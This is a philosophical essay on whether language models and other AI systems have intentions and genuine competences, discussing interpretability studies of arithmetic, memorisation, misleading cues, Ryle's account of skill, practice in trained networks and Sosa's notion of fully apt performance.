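The best candidates for having intentional aims are language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act over many steps. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town from 2023. The program stores each inhabitant's observations as text, and the language model draws conclusions from them, writes plans, and uses both to choose actions. *AI Wellbeing* emphasises that this design is familiar from folk psychology, our everyday way of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. We explain a person's trip to the shop by her plan to buy milk, so it seems natural to explain an agent's behaviour by its plan as well.

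*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have genuine intentions or the forms of agency people attribute to them. It also disputes an argument based on Millikan's view that words are about things when they serve their function by exploiting a mapping between themselves and the world (*Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, 2024). The argument is that a language model's words meet this condition. The 2026 paper replies that, even so, the model may not be performing the mapping intentionally.

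This reply is correct. Being about something is different from intending something, and a function can provide the first without the second. But it defeats only one argument for intentions, and the case for language agents doesn't depend on Millikan. DeVilling also assumes, without arguing for it, that language models have no beliefs or intentional states.

We can make more progress by asking what intentions do. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines an intention as a choice with commitment, and takes several of its roles from the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent with an intention has to work out how to achieve it, rules out conflicting intentions, and tracks whether its attempts are succeeding. The agent need not intend every side effect that it expects.

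Suppose a language model that understands instructions runs inside an agent that has been told to win a chess game. The agent writes down a plan to attack the enemy king, considers a move, notices that the move would lose its queen, and looks for another way to continue the attack. When the opponent blocks the attack, it revises the plan. It expects its moves to use up time on the clock, but it wouldn't choose a move just to use up time. To some extent, then, the agent is attempting to win. If it overlooks an enemy knight and loses its queen, it has failed at something it was attempting, whereas a model that outputs the same move while continuing the record of a stranger's game may have predicted perfectly.

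Whether the plan fills these roles depends on how it affects what the agent does next, even if the model produced it by predicting what a chess player would plan, much as Karvonen's model writes the moves a weak player would make. If we secretly replaced the plan with one to force a draw and the agent's moves didn't change, the plan would not be guiding them. If the agent began to exchange pieces and steer towards drawn positions, and found new ways to do so when the opponent interfered, the plan would be guiding it in much the way that Sosa's definition requires.

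An agent can pass this test for one task and fail it for another, for example if it loses track of its plan in a long game. This fits the view that agency comes in degrees. It also suggests that the intention, if there is one, belongs to the running agent with its stored plan and not to the weights alone, since the same weights could also be continuing a beginner's game in another conversation. Sceptics can still argue that intending requires more than performing these roles, such as consciousness or aims of one's own. But they would then need to explain why Sosa's definition, which doesn't explicitly require either, is too weak.

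## Manifestation: correct outputs that come from skill, memory or a misleading cue

Once we know what an output is supposed to achieve, we can usually tell whether it succeeded, but it is harder to tell whether the success manifests a competence, and which one. For example, a network that receives 36 + 59 could output 95 in any of four ways. It may have used a procedure that works for any two numbers. It may have combined many partial rules, such as "even plus odd is odd", that together single out the answer. It may have stored this sum during training. Or it may have responded to the look of the exercise, because most exercises that looked like this one happened to have the answer 95.

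### A general procedure

The clearest evidence of a general procedure comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a relative of today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums.

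Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the trained network adds. It represents each number as an angle, adds the angles and reads off the answer. More exactly, it turns the numbers *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. It combines these using trigonometric identities such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

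and gives each candidate answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. One value of *k* would not be enough, because with *k* = 14, for example, a number eight away from the right answer scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the cosines for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number eight away from it only about 1.4.

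Patterns like these could be present in a network that doesn't rely on them, so the researchers also removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70 per cent. When they removed the internal activity that carries the five frequencies, the error rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 that random guessing would give.

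When this network outputs 7 for 100 + 20, its success manifests a competence for addition modulo 113. It also passes Ward's test, because the same computation best explains why the network correctly answers nearly all the sums that were not in its training data. The competence is narrow, since the network can't receive a number above 112, but it is general within that range.

### A patchwork of partial rules

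Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, but how they do it is less clear. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, chiefly Llama3-8B. They gave the models short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, with numbers up to 1,000 for Llama3-8B. The models had to answer without writing out their working.

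To find the parts of the model that mattered, the researchers replaced a part's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, 1.5 per cent of the layer, were enough to produce correct answers. Of these, 91 per cent followed a recognisable rule. One becomes active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain interval. Given 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they give it the highest score.

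Disabling the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy, which had been 95 per cent, by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the failures, although the researchers had suspected that too few rules did. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on those problems. The researchers conclude that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than by a single algorithm or by simply memorising the answers.

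A right answer from such a bag of rules may manifest a competence for arithmetic, even though none of the rules amounts to adding or subtracting. The method that children learn at school also has parts that can't add on their own, such as a table of one-digit sums and a rule for carrying. Sosa doesn't require the basis of a competence to be tidy. The range of problems that the rules cover together seems more important.

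In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses a memorised table to establish that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Neither pathway could do the sum alone, but together they make a good method. For any estimate from 91 to 99, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, so the estimate can be off by as much as four without changing the answer.

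The part of Claude that handles "6 plus 9" also helps it predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. When the researchers swapped in the part for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model reuses the ability. But *Circuit Tracing* explains that the method it introduces follows the steps of a "replacement model", in which components that are easier to interpret approximate parts of the real one, so the account could be wrong about Claude in places. Claude's own explanation, that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, doesn't settle the matter.

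*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a more orderly account of three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent each number from 0 to 99 as a point on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line that tracks the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 10 numbers, for example, tracks the last digit. The models then seem to combine the points for the two numbers into the point for their sum, much as the small network combines angles.

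To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the model's representation of that number with the point on their helix for the right one. At best, this raised the right answer's score by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the model's own activity for the right number. A fit without circles raised it by 3.1. Deleting the helix from the model's activity did about as much harm as deleting its whole representation of the number.

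*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues from research of this kind that Llama-3.1-8B has machinery for any kind of addition, so we can expect the model to handle sums it has never seen, as long as that machinery continues to control its outputs. The helix experiments don't support quite so strong a conclusion. Kantamneni and Tegmark used only numbers below 100. On these sums Llama-3.1-8B was right 98 per cent of the time, but GPT-J, which seems to use the same procedure, was right only 80.5 per cent of the time. GPT-J also appears to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. A model can have a general procedure and carry it out badly, so finding the procedure doesn't tell us how far to trust the answers.

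The two accounts may partly describe the same thing at different scales. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be detecting one point on the circle of ten steps. But Nikankin and colleagues think such periodic features are only part of the mechanism, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes how language models do arithmetic as an open question.

On either account, a right answer to a two-digit sum comes from an organised disposition to get such sums right, so it manifests a competence for small sums and is apt. The dispute matters more for how far that competence extends. If a model has only rules that cover numbers up to 1,000, a right answer to a twenty-digit sum needs some other explanation.

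### Recall of a stored answer

Early in its training, the small network had memorised about 3,800 answers but had not yet learned to add, so it got the sums in its training set right and most others wrong. Training continued on the same sums, with a constant pressure to keep the weights small. Nanda and colleagues found that the network built its trigonometric procedure between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass through the data, and had lost most of its stored answers by about the 14,000th. Its accuracy on unseen sums jumped only after about 10,000 passes, a delayed improvement that researchers call "grokking".

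Throughout this change the network kept giving the right answers to its training sums. If 100 + 20 was one of them, the network output 7 after 1,400 passes and also after 20,000. The earlier answer manifested a memory of that sum, and the later one manifested a competence to add. Nanda and colleagues detected the difference by removing the five frequencies from the network's output. At first this did little harm to its performance on the training sums, but the harm grew as the new procedure took over.

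Remembering is a competence too. Most adults recall that 7 × 8 is 56 without working it out, and we wouldn't call their answer lucky. A recalled answer can therefore be apt, at least if the aim is just to give the right answer. But it manifests only a memory for particular answers, so it isn't evidence of an ability to answer problems that haven't been memorized. If the aim is to solve an equation, someone who recites the solution hasn't attempted to do so.

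The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a giant table of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally like this. The models memorise some of their training text word for word, but their capacity for this is limited, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in the training data. Memorisation is a more realistic worry for particular tests, because the same or very similar questions may have been in the training data.

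### Cues that accompany the right answer

In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans seemed to answer sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching his questioners, who unwittingly moved when he reached the right number of taps. If the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans usually got it wrong.

A language model could make verbs agree with their subjects by copying the number of the nearest noun, which is often the subject. This cue fails for "The keys to the cabinet", which needs "are" although the nearest noun is singular. Linguists have tested models with phrases like this since 2016 by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to "are" and "is". According to Millière and Buckner, a large body of such tests suggests that modern models follow the structure of the sentence. They also describe a study in which researchers erased information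 about singular and plural from a model's internal activity. The model became worse at agreement, so it must have been using that information.

Suppose, however, that a model does rely on the nearest noun, and that this gives the right verb in 95 per cent of everyday sentences. The model is then reliable in everyday conditions. When it correctly continues "The dog" with "barks", its success manifests a competence to match the verb to the nearest noun. This competence is useful, but it is not the grammatical competence we might attribute to a model with such a good record.

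It isn't always obvious which cues are misleading. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash also relies on a cue, but measles causes the rash, so we can expect the two to go together in new patients. English grammar, by contrast, doesn't make a verb agree with the nearest noun. Clever Hans is an odd case by this standard, because the right answer did cause the cue, through a questioner who had worked it out and whose competence in arithmetic explained Hans's success.

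### Altering a familiar problem

In an old riddle, a father and son are in a car crash. The father dies, and at the hospital the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses altered versions in which the mother dies in the crash or the riddle stresses that the surgeon is a man. Language models still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. The reports cited in the paper are from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well do better.

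The altered riddle is informative because the old answer is now wrong. A problem that is merely new tests something different.

| How the network got the original answer | A new problem of the same kind | The old problem, changed so that the old answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General procedure | Right, apart from slips | Right, apart from slips |
| Partial rules | Right where the rules cover it | Right if the rules respond to the change |
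| Recall | No better than a guess | The old answer, if the change is easy to miss |
| Cue | Right if the cue still accompanies the right answer | Wrong if the cue is still there |

The researchers could easily test the small network on new problems because they had chosen its training sums. Companies usually keep the training data of large models secret, so outsiders can rarely show that a model has seen a particular test. Grzankowski and colleagues call questions written specially for a test the gold standard, but they also ask how new such a question must be. Changing only the names in a story hardly makes a new problem, and a model that had stored the original might still pass. There is no agreed threshold, and people also do much better on problems with a familiar form.

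Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 published problems. It solves 88 of them when we change the names and 60 when we change the numbers. The drop to 60 suggests that the model recalled many of the original answers, or used some method that failed on the new numbers. It may also have recalled the original answers to the other 60, and calculated only when the numbers were new. A test with altered problems can therefore show that a model has a competence without showing that its original success manifested it.

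### Two errors that cancel

Suppose a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and test software, writes a program that calculates hotel bills. Rooms cost the same every night. A guest who arrives on Monday and leaves on Friday stays four nights, but the agent's first function also counts the day of departure and returns 5. Its second function calculates the charge but leaves out one of the nights it is given, so it charges for 4. The two errors cancel out, so the bill is correct and the program passes all its tests.

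The agent used a good deal of programming skill, and the bill would have been wrong without it. Even so, the pass is not apt, for the same reason the archer's hit was not apt when a second gust undid the effect of the first. The agent made both errors itself, with no outside interference, but its programming skill doesn't explain why the second error made up for the first.

The agent got the program right by luck, but the finished program is reliable because its two errors cancel for every stay. If we tested only the program, we would never find a wrong output, however many times we ran it.

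Repeated trials have to test the agent instead. Suppose we ask it to write the program 1,000 times, starting afresh each time, and it miscounts the days in 20 per cent of runs and, independently, leaves out a night in 10 per cent.

| What happens | Number of runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither error | 720 | Pass |
| Only the miscount | 180 | Fail |
| Only the missing night | 80 | Fail |
| Both errors | 20 | Pass |

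The agent passes 740 times, and only 20 of these passes depend on cancelling errors. Of the 200 runs with a miscount, 180 fail, so this route works only one time in ten. That makes it a good candidate for deviance on Shepherd's account.

If the agent had left out a night in all 200 runs with a miscount and in no others, the match would hardly be a coincidence. The agent might have detected that its count was one too high and corrected for it clumsily, in which case the pass might be apt.

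For a particular run, we could go back to just before the agent wrote the second function, correct the first function and let the agent continue. If it still leaves out a night, the second error didn't depend on the first. We could also look in the network's internal activity for a sign that it had represented the extra day. If we found one, we could remove it and check whether the second function changed, much as Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from their network. It also helps to test each step separately, as with Mantel's sub-competences, since the first function fails as soon as someone uses it to calculate the number of nights.

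Errors can cancel for reasons other than luck. In Llama3-8B, the neuron for answers between 150 and 180 boosts many wrong answers to 226 − 68 along with the right one, and other neurons have to offset the boost to the wrong ones. The model normally gets its answers this way, and training adjusted the neurons together until their combined effect was usually right. The coding agent's two errors, by contrast, cancelled by luck, because nothing had adjusted them to each other.

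### Fragile performance as evidence against an ability

Some critics use evidence like this to argue that language models lack the mental abilities that people attribute to them. Grzankowski and colleagues call one version of this argument the robustness strategy, and illustrate it with a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor should suspect that she has memorised the answers or cheated. Similarly, a model that has an ability should succeed at every kind of task that the ability is sufficient for. If it fails at one, the ability may no longer be the best explanation of its successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

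Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such evidence can be relevant, but reply that a failure often has another explanation. A model may miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because it receives the word as tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters. Its problem is then more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. In the vocabulary of dispositions, the tokens mask the ability. We can test this explanation by putting spaces between the letters. If the model then counts correctly, it probably had the ability already.

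Grzankowski and colleagues also point out that people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", without noticing that it was Noah who built the Ark. People who study a list with words like "bed", "rest" and "tired" often remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it. We don't conclude that these people can't understand questions or remember words. Grzankowski and colleagues think the models' mistake about the surgeon may have much the same explanation as the Moses mistake, since in both cases a familiar question brings up a learned answer too quickly.

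It is also unclear how closely a system must resemble a human to have a given ability. People usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against their beliefs, but it would be odd to deny that something has beliefs merely because it lacks this feeling. Hardly any other system will qualify if we require every human feature, but if we require very few, even a simple chess computer will qualify.

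These are good replies to anyone who infers from a few failures that a model can't reason, but they are less helpful for judging whether a particular success came from reasoning. Someone who answers "two" to the question about Moses may be quite capable of checking who built the Ark, but the answer doesn't manifest that capability, and wouldn't have even if the question had correctly named Noah. Likewise, a model might be able to reason about families and still have answered the original riddle from memory.

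The comparison with people also has limits. If we could explain away every failure as a mask or a bias, no result could count against an ability. Grzankowski and colleagues grant that a catastrophic enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence that the ability is missing. Most real cases are less clear, because models make mistakes that people wouldn't make on some tasks and match or surpass people on others.

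### Causal history as evidence against an ability

The other argument that Grzankowski and colleagues discuss, the etiological strategy, starts from the causes of a model's behaviour. In one version, the fact that a model learned to predict the next token, or that it multiplies matrices, is supposed to explain its output without needing reasoning or belief. Another version uses the causes to rule an ability out. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model's text can't be based on communicative intent or any model of the reader's mind, partly because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

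Next-token prediction makes an ability superfluous as an explanation only if the two explanations compete and prediction is the better one. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that either condition usually holds. We can explain what people do by their neurons without denying that they have beliefs. Predicting the next token after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetical task, so a model might learn to add in order to predict. Initial training rewards a model for predicting tokens, but Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer from this that the model does nothing else. Explaining an output as next-token prediction is also uninformative, because the explanation fits any output. If we say that a model can work out what people believe, we predict that it will succeed at other tasks requiring this ability, and we can test that prediction.

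The argument that a model's history rules out an ability has two weak points. First, models may well have learned to represent people's intentions, for instance when training rewarded them for answers that people preferred. Second, it is often unclear whether the ability requires what the model lacks. Cognitive scientists disagree, for example, about whether consciousness requires a body.

The small network is another reason to doubt that a general account of training can settle such questions. Its training sums and objective never changed, but it recalled its answers at first and later calculated them. Someone who knew only how it was trained couldn't have told which it was doing.

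A more specific history can be much better evidence. If a question and its answer appeared hundreds of times in the training data, recall is a serious alternative to reasoning as an explanation of a right answer. A model that relies on recall should do worse when we change the question. Grzankowski and colleagues allow that causal history can sometimes provide a competing explanation. A model that learned from people's descriptions of their experiences could produce such descriptions without having any experiences. Even so, a contaminated test shows only that a model could have recalled the answer. To find out whether it did, we have to alter the problem or inspect the model's workings.

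Grzankowski and colleagues defend a view they call modest inflationism. People readily attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to language models, and they think we may take these attributions seriously unless there is good evidence against them. They restrict this view to states understood in undemanding terms, such as a belief that consists in an internal state with the right content and effects, and they urge more caution about consciousness. A competence in Sosa's sense is fairly undemanding too. But people's readiness to attribute an ability is weak evidence for it when they have seen only right answers. Anyone who tested the small network only on its training sums after the first 1,400 passes would have said that it could add.

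## Habit, skill and judging one's own chances

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle shows that a skilled act and a habitual one can look exactly alike. One boy can answer a multiplication problem correctly by rote while thinking about cricket, and another can get the same answer by working it out. Ryle tells the two kinds of act apart by how the person would cope with difficulties and what the person would learn from them.

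Most of us walk along a pavement without minding our steps. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, in a high wind, thinks about what he is doing, tests his footing and is ready for emergencies. He tends not to repeat his mistakes, and he keeps any trick that works. Ryle says that a merely habitual performance is a replica of earlier ones, but in skilled practice "one performance is modified by its predecessors. The agent is still learning."

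We acquire habits through drill, which imposes repetition until the response is automatic. An army recruit learns to slope arms this way and could eventually do it in his sleep. Nobody can read maps in his sleep, and learning to read them takes what Ryle calls training, which includes some drill but also uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgement. A habit also tends to take one form, as smoking does, whereas a skill can take indefinitely many.

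Skill doesn't require being able to state rules. Ryle describes a boy who learns chess by watching others and noticing which of his own moves they accept. The boy knows how to play if he normally makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent cheats, even if he can't say what the rules are. So learning from game records alone doesn't show that Karvonen's chess model lacks skill. This leaves open whether the model could keep learning as it played.

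### Abilities that take practice

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Victoria McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, apply Ryle's distinctions to AI. They first distinguish objects from agents. A glass is fragile simply because of its molecular structure. Agents have to acquire their abilities through practice, which means intentionally doing something close to what they want to be able to do and adjusting their behavior in response to feedback.

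Abilities also fade without practice. A dog whose master disappears will gradually stop sitting on command, and people lose a second language if they never speak it. Practice therefore creates and maintains abilities, at least in living things. Kasirzadeh and McGeer grant that neural tinkering could in principle produce the same ability in a creature that had never practised.

They place both habits and skills among the abilities of agents. Practice keeps a habit stable but continually revises a skill. They think this explains how a skilled person can respond suitably to such a huge range of circumstances. The person keeps adjusting as new circumstances come up, so the skill is in effect spread out over time, and the brain doesn't already have to be set up for all of them, which seems incredible.

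A traditional chess program follows rules that its programmers wrote. If an opponent finds a strategy that beats it, the program will keep losing to that strategy. Kasirzadeh and McGeer conclude that such programs have only the kind of disposition that objects have. A reinforcement-learning system starts with random trials and develops sophisticated tactics through rewards and penalties, so Kasirzadeh and McGeer credit it with something like an agent's abilities. But these abilities differ enough from human ones that the two writers call them "blended".

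One of their main examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but they confuse its parts. They call its tree search the "policy network" and say its value network learned from experts' moves. Silver and colleagues (2016), who built AlphaGo, describe a policy network that proposes moves, a value network that estimates who will win from a position, and a search that uses both. The policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves, and a copy of it then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The value network learned from the results of self-play.

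AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network that had only imitated experts than with the copy that had improved through self-play. Its selection of moves to consider therefore came from imitating people, and only its estimate of who was winning came from trial and error. Kasirzadeh and McGeer also list a 2019 text generator among their reinforcement-learning systems, though it learned by predicting text. The distinction between systems that practise and systems that don't is less clear than their two categories suggest.

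### Four comparisons with human abilities

Kasirzadeh and McGeer compare human abilities with those of reinforcement-learning systems in four respects, starting with how they are acquired. People learn in varied surroundings, and their teachers know which mistakes beginners usually make. Simpler artificial systems learn from a fixed body of training data, and it can be hard to tell which features of the data they have picked up. More advanced ones can carry some of what they learn from one task to another. Unlike people, all of these systems can be copied once they are trained, and the copies need no training of their own.

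Artificial systems seem to have an advantage in maintaining skills, because a network whose weights stay fixed does not get worse without practice, as a violinist does after a year of not playing. Kasirzadeh and McGeer suggest that this stability may have a drawback. The human brain needs constant practice because it is constantly changing, and this may be why human abilities work in a wider range of conditions.

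The reliability of a disposition depends on its strength and robustness. A disposition is strong if it rarely fails in the conditions that suit it, and robust if many conditions suit it. A dog that always sits for its master and never for anyone else has a strong but not very robust disposition to sit. People get tired or distracted, which weakens even a well-developed skill. Simpler artificial systems don't get tired, but they may fail after a slight change that wouldn't affect a person's performance, so their failures are hard to predict. Advanced systems generalise better but may need more computation, and can perform poorly without it. For example, after nine rounds of repair, KataGo usually lost to one new attack when it searched little, but hardly ever lost to it when it searched more.

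The last comparison is of adaptability, which Kasirzadeh and McGeer regard as the hallmark of human skill. Someone who can drive soon adapts to an unfamiliar car or to driving on the other side of the road. Simpler artificial systems can mostly do only what they were trained to do, so their abilities are more like habits. Advanced systems can transfer some of what they have learned, but often need further training to do so. Kasirzadeh and McGeer think artificial systems still adapt much less well than people. They leave open whether future systems could respond to reasons. They think a system that could do so would be responsible for its actions in at least a basic sense.

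These comparisons are sensible, but they don't establish that the systems have the kind of abilities agents have. Practice was supposed to both create and maintain an ability, but under the second comparison, a trained network's ability needs no maintenance. The argument that the network has an agent's ability therefore depends on how it acquired that ability.

### Does the network practise?

Reinforcement learning resembles practice in that a network produces an output and gets a score, and its later outputs improve. Kasirzadeh and McGeer's definition of practice, however, requires an agent to do something intentionally and then reshape its own behaviour, whereas the training algorithm reshapes a network by calculating how each weight should change and changing it. They mention in a footnote that people sometimes temper glass with heat or chemicals to alter its properties. Nobody would say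 that the glass had practised, and perhaps a trained network is like glass that engineers have tempered millions of times.

I don't think the comparison with a pane of glass is quite fair, because the changes to a network depend on its own outputs, while the treatment of a pane needn't depend on how that pane has performed. In this respect training a network is more like training a dog. The dog sits, gets a biscuit, and its brain changes without the dog trying to change it. Kasirzadeh and McGeer count sitting on command as an ability of an agent. If practice requires a deliberate attempt to improve, the dog probably doesn't practise either, and in that case we can't object that the network makes no such attempt.

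The dog still differs from the network in that the processes that change the dog's brain are part of the dog. We could treat the network and the training algorithm as one system that practises roughly as the dog does. But people normally use the network without the algorithm, so the system that practised would be larger than the one that performs.

People also choose what to practise. A pianist who stumbles over a bar will play it slowly twenty times. Self-play is similar to a limited extent, because the opponent improves along with the network and the problems get harder. But self-play left KataGo vulnerable to the cyclic attack, and its developers had to add suitable positions to its training. A human player who had lost that way would probably have worked on the weakness themselves. Unlike glass or a hand-written program, a network acquires abilities through feedback on its own performance,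 but much of what makes practice a person's own activity, including the choice of what to work on, happens outside the network.

### Skill when the weights are fixed

Kasirzadeh and McGeer complained that the traditional chess program would keep losing to the same strategy. The same is true of KataGo while its weights are fixed. The expert who learned the cyclic attack could keep using it to beat a public version, and that version could not learn from its losses. If this failing shows that the chess program has no skill, it seems to show that KataGo has none either.

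But Ryle's account combines two kinds of adaptation, fitting a performance to the circumstances and changing one's ability as a result of the performance. A pianist who could no longer form lasting memories might still adjust to an unfamiliar piano and recover smoothly from a wrong note, but she would learn nothing lasting from the concert. It seems clear that she would still have her skill, although she could no longer improve it. KataGo also adapts in the first way, since it responds well to positions that nobody has played before. Ryle may be right about how people normally keep and develop their skills, but it doesn't follow that a skill disappears when learning stops.

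Trained networks also weaken the argument that a skill must be spread out over time. Nanda and colleagues' small network was ready for any of its sums at any given moment because it had a general procedure. A fixed structure can be prepared for new circumstances, but it can't repair gaps in its own preparation.

Language models can do some of this within a single conversation. A coding agent may run its program, read the error message, rewrite the faulty function and avoid that mistake for the rest of the session. Its earlier attempts modify its later ones, though its weights don't change. The improvement usually ends with the session unless the agent stores notes that it can read next time. If it does, the improved skill belongs to the agent and its notes together, because the same model without the notes would repeat the mistake.

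Research on continual learning looks for ways to keep changing a model's weights after the initial training. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe a model that writes its own training examples when it receives new material. An ordinary algorithm then updates the weights on those examples, and the researchers reward the model for writing examples that lead to better results. This is closer to practice than most training, since the model's own output determines what it studies. Continual learning also makes the second of Kasirzadeh and McGeer's comparisons less favourable to machines. Training on new material can damage older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, so a network that kept learning might need to keep practising too.

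### Choosing when to shoot

Being good at something often includes knowing when not to try. A basketball player who shoots from the halfway line with plenty of time left has chosen foolishly even if the ball goes in, and Carter observes in *Sosa on Knowledge, Judgment and Guessing* that her coach would be right to say so. Sosa calls the ability to judge whether to try a second-order competence, because it is a competence to assess one's other competences in the circumstances.

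*Hoops and Barns* (Kelp, Boult and colleagues, 2017) compares two players who both score from just inside the range where they are reliable enough. One shoots because she knows she is in range. The other has no clear idea where her range ends, and might just as easily have shot from too far away. Both shots are apt, since both successes manifest the competence to shoot from that distance, but only the first is fully apt. Sosa describes a fully apt performance as "guided to aptness through the agent's reflectively apt risk assessment".

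A fully apt shot must be guided by the player's judgement that it would be apt. Suppose a player judges this competently and correctly, but then tosses a coin to decide whether to shoot. If she shoots and scores, the judgement and the shot are both apt, but the shot isn't fully apt because the judgement didn't lead to it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Judgment and Agency* likewise says that full aptness is more than the conjunction of first-order and second-order aptness.

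How reliable a shot needs to be depends on the state of the game. Sosa mentions the time remaining, the positions of the player's team-mates and whether the shot is worth three points. A shot from the halfway line is reasonable when the clock is about to run out.

Someone can also be very good at a task and bad at judging their chances of success. Sosa describes a patient at an eye test who believes he is guessing at the letters on a low line of the chart, although he gets that line right year after year. His answers are apt, and Sosa grants him a low grade of knowledge of the letters. Carter thinks the patient's view of his own reliability matters more than Sosa allows, and denies that such a guess is knowledge. Both accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the patient's eyesight is competent. We should therefore be careful about inferring from a model's poor judgement of its chances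 that it lacks the ability.

Kelp and colleagues argue that Sosa's standard is too demanding. They imagine another player who knows her range and shoots from inside it. An angry fan throws a tomato that would have made her miss, but a man in the stands happens to stand up and is hit instead. Her shot could easily have failed, so on their reading of Sosa it was not fully apt. But no coach would blame her for failing to check for tomatoes, and it would be odd to give the prize for best shot to someone else. They suggest that full aptness should ignore such negligible risks. Brogaard writes in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility* that by 2021 Sosa had come to require the second-order assessment to be safe only for his highest grade of knowledge.

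### The timing of the judgement

Buhr and colleagues raise a worry about when the player has to make her judgement. Sosa says in a footnote that the second-order awareness doesn't have to be conscious or come before the performance, but it is also supposed to guide the performance. Suppose a player takes a risky shot without thinking, scores, and works out the next day that it was her best option. Her conclusion can't have guided the shot. Buhr and colleagues say that how a simultaneous judgement could guide a performance would need explaining, perhaps by psychology, and conclude that in many interesting cases the judgement has to come first.

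They are right about the next day. But requiring a separate earlier judgement fits badly with Ryle's view, since he denies that acting intelligently consists of first considering what to do and then doing it. A good player on a fast break may show her sense of her range by shooting from five metres and passing from eight, without ever considering it. Simultaneous guidance is easier to understand in longer performances. The mountaineer judges each foothold before stepping on it, while he is already crossing the rocks, and turns back if they get too icy.

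Buhr and colleagues also ask what makes the second-order judgement reliable. If it has to be fully apt, it seems to need a third judgement to guide it, and so on without end. Sosa replies that each further level adds less, and that humans soon lack the competence to go further. Buhr and colleagues prefer to stop the regress by describing in more detail the competences the judgement uses, such as the ability to check whether one's beliefs fit together. This approach seems useful for networks too, because asking a model how confident it is in its own confidence may just repeat the original mistake, while a different kind of check might catch it.

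### Measuring self-assessment

Someone's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often they succeed, so that they complete about 70 per cent of the tasks they give themselves a 70 per cent chance of completing. Calibration is only one aspect of judging one's chances, as a made-up example shows. Three models attempt the same 100 tasks. Each solves 45 of the 50 easy tasks and 15 of the 50 hard ones, but they state different levels of confidence beforehand.

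| Model | Confidence on easy tasks | Confidence on hard tasks | Overconfidence | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% | 30% | 0 points | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| C | 95% | 85% | 30 points | 0.30 | 0.81 |

*Blind Spots* (2026) uses overconfidence and the Brier score to assess how well language models predict their success at command-line tasks. Overconfidence here is the average stated confidence minus the success rate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

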